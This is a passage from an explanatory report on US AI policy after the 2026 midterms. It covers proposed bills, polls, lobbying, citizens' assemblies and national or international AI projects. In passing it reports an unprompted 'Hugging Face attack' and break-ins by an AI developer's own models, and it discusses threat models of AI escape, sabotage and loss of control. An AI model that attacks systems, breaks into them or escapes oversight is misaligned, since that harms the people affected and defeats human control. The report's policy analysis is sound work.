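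Trump told the New York Times after the election that he has "total veto power" but would consider good ideas, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that Trump might be persuaded on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day".

Congress can do some things without the president's support. It can attach AI rules to bills that must pass every year, such as the defence budget, which a president is reluctant to veto. The Senate can reject nominees for jobs that involve AI. Committees can also make executives testify under oath, so the companies would have to answer to something close to Bovens's forum. Wiblin would ask which models the companies are training now, and whether they have hidden any embarrassing safety tests. A committee can't fine a company for a bad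 answer, but executives who lie to it commit a crime.

Democrats may lose time arguing over who should do this work. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special AI committee, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a similar idea there to protect their jurisdictions. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said in November that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams.

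Wiblin expects that overriding Trump or changing his mind would take an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack, so he wants people to draft good legislation in advance. Congress can move quickly after a disaster. It passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the NSA later stretched the law to cover phone records. A legislature that waits for a crisis may act in time but still give the executive powers it didn't intend to.

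### What the bills would do

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its main provisions:

- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models.
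- The agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.
- People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".
- The United States would seek international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

The definition of superintelligence is broad enough to cover any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would call such a system AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that one already exists. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This second criterion is closer to the danger the sponsors fear, but harder to test for.

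The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to Landes (2026) in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. It would last until the government had created the agency and written its rules. If that took a year, the pause would outlast the American lead over China, so anyone who worries about displacement has good reason to want a deadline. But the pause also changes the industry's incentives, because companies usually gain when regulation is late, but under this bill they would want the agency to open as soon as possible. Sanders used the same idea in March in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards.

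Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal took a narrower approach in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and gives the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill's text on congress.wiki bars developers from deploying such a model unless they comply, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a year of violations would cost $365 million, or about half a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, which a company might pay to release a model before its rivals.

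Senator Amy Klobuchar is working on a bill that would make developers test their models with government experts, mainly for nuclear and biological dangers. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that the bill may have the best chance of reaching 60 votes because Senator Ted Cruz, who then chaired the Senate committee responsible for much of AI policy, had shown interest. But an agreement limited to weapons could leave out unprompted attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

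Other lawmakers prefer liability. Trahan plans a bill clarifying that companies can be responsible for harm their AI systems cause, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, would let people sue over defective AI as they can over a defective car. Liability needs no new agency, and it gives the company that knows most about a model a reason to make it safe. It works badly for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

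### What do voters want?

Voters want more regulation, but the polls are less clear about how much they would give up for it.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election Day exit polling, 3 November 2026 | How much AI and data centres influenced people's votes | 56% said they were "crucial" or "a major factor" |
| NBC exit poll, 3 November 2026 | Whether AI will do society more harm or more good | Two-thirds said more harm |
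| Reuters poll, October 2026 | Whether the administration and Congress take AI's risks seriously enough | Most voters said no, and wanted new rules |
| Polls that Wiblin cites | Whether to keep safety rules even if they slow development | Four in five said yes, including almost 80% of Republicans |
| Polls that Wiblin cites | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 67% said too quickly and 2% too slowly |

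Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives the first figure, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the second. The question about safety and speed seems to come from a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, which offered a choice between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. This is a real trade-off, and the answer was lopsided, but the question didn't say how much slower development would be or what disadvantages a slowdown might have. A version that mentioned losing the lead to China would probably get a closer result.

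The 56% figure is easy to misread because it combines AI with data centres, which many people oppose over electricity bills and noise. Someone can also call AI a major factor while caring more about something else. The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* attributes the result mostly to high prices and the war with Iran, and Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash.

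Local votes are similarly ambiguous. Landes reports that around 33 of roughly 45 data-centre measures restricted building and passed, while NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. Either way, people were mostly voting about costs and disruption where they live. Democrats therefore have a mandate to regulate AI, but not clearly one for an indefinite pause. If voters blame a slowdown for lost jobs or higher prices, support could fall quickly.

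### Money, lobbyists, expertise and secrecy

Two groups spent heavily on AI in the midterms. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which Amodei helps fund, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit puts spending at $54 million or more for Leading the Future and over $63 million for Public First.

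Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17, but these results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Their biggest fight was over the congressional campaign of Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost the primary. After his defeat, employees pressed Brockman so hard that he cancelled another $25 million donation.

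Money may matter more after an election, because opponents can kill a bill by blocking it at any one stage of the legislative process. Political money is also often hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that the super PAC's nonprofit arm can run advertisements about issues without naming donors. Congress can't cap independent political spending, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that such caps violate free speech. But the same ruling upheld disclosure requirements, so Congress could require every group that spends this way, on either side, to name its original donors.

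Lobbying is harder to see than advertising. More than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken Colorado's AI Act, according to MacCleery's *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (2026). MacCleery, who has campaigned for safety rules for 25 years, treats the lobbying as evidence that industry has captured politics. Many ordinary businesses also opposed the Act, and some of their complaints about its cost may have been fair. A legislature could publish records of its meetings with lobbyists and the wording they propose, so that voters can see who asked for each change.

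Legislators also depend on the companies to explain what models can do. The remedy is to hire people who can find out independently. Wiblin suggests using a must-pass bill to fund the Commerce Department's AI testing centre properly. Paying 500 government specialists $400,000 each, about what Anthropic offers for entry-level jobs, would cost $200 million a year, less than half of what Elon Musk spent on the midterms. Congress would have to exempt these specialists from normal government salary limits, which are far lower.

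AI developers can keep safety incidents secret, so reporting should be compulsory. MacCleery helped create a database after defective Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles killed many people. Companies had to report deaths and injuries so that regulators could notice patterns early. A similar database for AI could collect reports of escapes, attempted sabotage and failed safeguards from every developer, and withhold details that would help attackers. Companies may still hide incidents, so whistleblowers would also need protection like California's.

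### Do the rules protect the biggest companies?

Critics such as Le Pogam say large companies will use regulation to keep smaller ones out. The frontier laws mostly avoid this by setting high thresholds. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 70 million hours of Nvidia H100 time, which costs around $140 million at $2 an hour, so a company that reaches the threshold can afford to publish a safety plan.

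The charge is stronger against the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is ten times lower, which brings the cost of a covered run down to about $14 million, an amount a well-funded start-up could afford. During the pause, the leading companies could presumably keep selling their existing models, while a newcomer couldn't train a competitor. Broad laws on consumer AI can also hurt small companies, because a start-up with ten employees may have to follow the same rules as Google.

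Political spending is mixed evidence on whether regulation protects the leading developers. Brockman gave $25 million to a group that opposes strict rules, which he would have had little reason to do if regulation simply protected the leaders. Anthropic has more to gain from stricter bills, since it already does much of what they would require. Legislators could reduce its advantage by funding government tests through a charge on revenue, so that a small developer would pay less than a large one for the same test.

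### Asking the public directly

Elections let voters reject a politician, but they are a poor way to find out how much risk people would accept in exchange for new medicines or cheaper services. Citizens' assemblies try to answer such questions by giving a representative group evidence and time to discuss it, then asking for recommendations.

Taiwan is the most encouraging case. In March 2024 its government invited a random sample of people to discuss fake advertisements, many of them using AI to imitate celebrities. About 450 took part online in small groups. They supported making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for losses from fraud, and parliament passed a law along those lines in July. The problem was visible and few people defended scams, so agreement on frontier AI would probably take longer. Still, Taiwan went from discussion to law in four months, far less than the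 22 months New York's bill took from introduction to enforcement.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and the model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles. Anthropic later added a principle about accessibility for disabled people to the ones it used for Claude. The public therefore had a small effect on a real product, but Anthropic chose the question and decided which answers to use.

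The agency in the Sanders and Casar bill would have an advisory board of experts. They could estimate the chance that a model will cause a disaster, but they have no special authority to decide what chance is acceptable. Congress could ask a citizens' panel to decide that, and require the agency to follow the panel's answer or publicly explain why it hadn't. The panel could meet while the agency was still hiring, so it needn't delay the rules.

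## Would a state project or an alliance of democracies be more accountable?

Most of the AI bills in Congress would leave private companies in control of powerful AI. A government could instead buy a share of those companies, build the technology itself, or build it with allies. Elected officials would then have more control over AI, but they wouldn't necessarily be more accountable to the public.

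The table compares five arrangements. "Independent hands" are the people and organisations that would have to go along before anyone could misuse the system.

| Arrangement | Who authorises development | Who can stop it | What is secret | Independent hands | Rivals' likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private companies | The company, and a regulator for risky steps | The company, the regulator and the courts | Model weights and trade secrets | Many, including staff, evaluators, officials and competitors | Keep racing much as they do now |
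| Private companies with a public stake | The same, plus any public directors | The same, plus public shareholders if they have enough votes | The same, though public directors see more | Many, but fewer if one official controls both the shares and the regulator | Little change, or slightly less racing if they can buy shares too |
| One national project | The president, with money from Congress | The president, or Congress if it knows enough to cut off the money | Nearly everything | Few, in one chain of command | Race, spy or attack |
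| Alliance of democracies | Each government, for its own developers | Each government at home, while allies can withhold chips | Much of what governments share with each other | Several governments, one far stronger than the rest | Form a rival bloc and make their own chips |
| International laboratory | A council of governments | The council, or the host country by force | Model weights, if the staff can protect them | Many governments | Join if invited, otherwise build their own |

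The first row is roughly what Amodei wants for the United States. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before carrying passengers. He proposed outside testing and a government power to block models, both of which he later included in his five principles. The government could use that power only against dangers from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, so that a president couldn't easily turn it against a company he disliked. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's accompanying framework would also rate evaluators and assign them to developers, which would stop companies from picking lenient ones.

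Competing AI companies are a useful check on one another. Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A single national project would have no competitor to learn from in this way.

### The case for one national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025). He thought start-ups couldn't protect such a technology from Chinese spies and shouldn't be in charge of it. In his view, the government would have to take over, and a comfortable lead would give it time to work on safety. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like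 program" to build AGI.

A single project would also end the race among American companies by combining them. With no domestic rival to overtake it, the project could use much of the American lead over China for safety work. This is a serious reason for people who want restraint to support a single project, but a government that started one to win a race might not be willing to slow it down.

### Does the race defeat itself?

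Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then argue that racing would be self-defeating for three reasons:

1. **War.** China would see the American project as a threat to its survival, because superintelligence might disable its nuclear deterrent. It could attack the data centres before the project was finished.
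2. **Loss of control.** An advantage could be decisive only if AI improved so fast that rivals had no time to respond. Safety researchers would have no time either.
3. **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the project would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

The United States could avoid the risk of war if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race. It could try to hide the project, but the project's scale would make that very difficult. China might also hold back from attacking because it expected to win the race, but a race that close would leave no time for safety. Better security could keep Chinese spies from stealing the work and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

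Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than 50%.

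In another example, the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, but that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States doesn't. It considers both outcomes equally terrible, so it builds superintelligence. An agreement that reduced China's chance to below 10% would reverse that decision.

The argument is less convincing if the advantage is large but not decisive, because such an advantage might be worth racing for without frightening China into a war. Katzke and Futerman expected rivals to keep up if progress was gradual, but a rival short of chips might not. They also expected inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That was reasonable in 2024, but by 2026 companies were using the models they sold to the public to help build the next ones.

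More recent work has mostly strengthened the case against racing. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country losing the race might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, citing the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces. If he is right, much of the reason to race disappears, but leaders who wrongly feared a disarming attack might still fire first in a crisis. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

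### What Congress saw of the atomic bomb

Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and they learned very little about it. Vice President Harry Truman learned about it only after President Roosevelt died in April 1945, less than four months before Truman's government used the bomb on Hiroshima. Officials hid the project's cost of about $2 billion in the military budget, so Congress paid for the bomb without debating whether to build it.

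In 1946 Congress transferred the atomic programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president chose its five members and the Senate confirmed them. The law also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, which had more power over secret work than almost any other committee in the history of Congress. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed".

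The committee didn't always use that power for restraint. When the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, urged Truman to go ahead, and Truman did so in 1950. Legislators who know a programme's secrets can become its strongest supporters, and their colleagues lack the information to challenge them.

Officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. In a 1947 memo, the commission told staff not to release documents about experiments on humans if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The government didn't investigate these experiments thoroughly until the 1990s. The commission also had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety. Congress decided that these jobs conflicted, and in 1974 it abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate agency.

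Congress could design better oversight for a national AI project than it did for atomic energy. It could give the oversight committee its own technical staff, reserve seats for sceptics and keep the regulator separate from the builders. It would also have to act sooner than it did then, when it created the committee a year after Hiroshima.

### An alliance with limits on its own members

Amodei thinks a country three years behind in powerful AI could be as helpless as medieval swordsmen against modern marines. He therefore wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment, keep them from adversaries, coordinate safety rules and defend each other. Each government in this alliance would keep full authority over its own affairs, and companies could still build the models.

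He also worries about what those governments might do to their own citizens, since he doubts that AI can be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Members of the alliance would need safeguards like these:

- Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts, legislation and senior officials, and not just follow orders. A court or legal panel might have an off switch.
- Governments couldn't use fully autonomous weapons against people at home.
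- Agencies couldn't get around privacy law by buying personal data in bulk from companies.
- Anyone facing action by the government, such as a prosecution, could use AI at least as capable as the government's.

The last safeguard is the most original, but it would be hard to apply when the government's model was secret.

These limits also depend on enforcement. If the United States broke them, its allies would have to risk losing access to American models and chips to punish it. They have some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Withholding new equipment might restrain a government over several years, but existing American data centres would keep running, so it wouldn't stop a president from misusing an existing model in the meantime.

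A bloc could also provoke the rival it fears. When one side builds up its defences, the other may think an attack is coming and build up its own forces. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Katzke and Futerman point to an earlier essay in which Amodei wanted democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official could reasonably take this as a threat to the Communist Party's rule. The Decoder describes the thinking in Amodei's 2026 essay as "Cold War logic".

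Amodei answers that the alliance would welcome any country that met its standards, ideally the whole world. But to join, the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up much of the surveillance it uses to stay in power, so it is unlikely to find this offer attractive. The alliance might provoke China less if it promised to protect its members without seeking permanent superiority. Even then, Chinese planners would have to decide whether to believe the promise, because much of the military equipment would look the same either way.

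### An international laboratory

An international laboratory could include China from the start. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote on the governing council. No government could formally control a similar AI laboratory alone, and members would have less reason to race each other.

The laboratory would be more accountable to governments than to voters. Voters choose a government, which sends delegates to a council, which appoints a director. Voters who disliked a decision could change only their own country's vote. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* lists democratic accountability and the centralisation of power among the challenges for its proposal.

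Bostrom also thinks staff from many countries would make secrets hard to protect, and that the laboratory might take too long to set up. He adds that it wouldn't stop national projects unless its members separately agreed to close them. Intelsat, an international satellite consortium, gave every country an equal vote in one body and tied influence elsewhere to investment. The Soviet Union and its allies still built a competing system.

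### What would shareholders control?

Bostrom prefers what he calls open global investment. Companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy shares, with each foreign country limited to perhaps 20%. He hopes rivals who owned part of the leading company would feel less need to race or sabotage it.

Bostrom argues that share ownership worldwide would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for an American project in which every American had an equal say. But the difference is small, and a shareholder's votes depend on wealth. By his figures, the richest 1% of Americans own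 54% of the country's publicly traded shares.

Governments could still block dangerous products under his plan, but he wants to make it hard for them to seize the company. The company might spread its data centres across several countries, or let a group of foreign governments shut them down if the United States took it over. Politicians and other influential people who owned shares would also have a financial reason to defend the company. That might protect it from a reckless president, but officials who were profiting from a dangerous model would also have a reason not to stop it.

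In the United States, the main proposals for public ownership differ greatly in how much control they would give the public:

- In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to make the largest AI companies hand over 50% of their stock. A commission of seven would vote the shares, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.
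- Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5%, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.
- Trump has said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he pointed to the government's 9.9% of Intel, which came without a board seat.
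- Anthropic planned to put 5% of its own shares into a public benefit fund, subject to shareholder approval. The company would own the fund, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), so this would give the public money but no votes.

Even a 50% stake might not give the public control. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so if the public owned half of the ordinary shares, and all of them carried votes, it would have only about 25% of the vote. A 5% stake would give it about 2.5%. Board seats therefore matter more than the number of shares, and in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposes that the government have equal representation on each company's board.

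David Sacks objected that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. The danger of such a fusion is greatest if a president can dismiss the commissioners, because the president could then direct the companies' owners, their regulators and the army that buys their models.

Public ownership could also make restraint less popular. Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. If a long pause halved the companies' value, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion and payments might fall. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, the government would then have a reason to promote the industry it was supposed to regulate. Congress could avoid some of this conflict by giving the public shares without votes and leaving safety decisions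 to a separate regulator, which can block a model without owning any of the company that made it.
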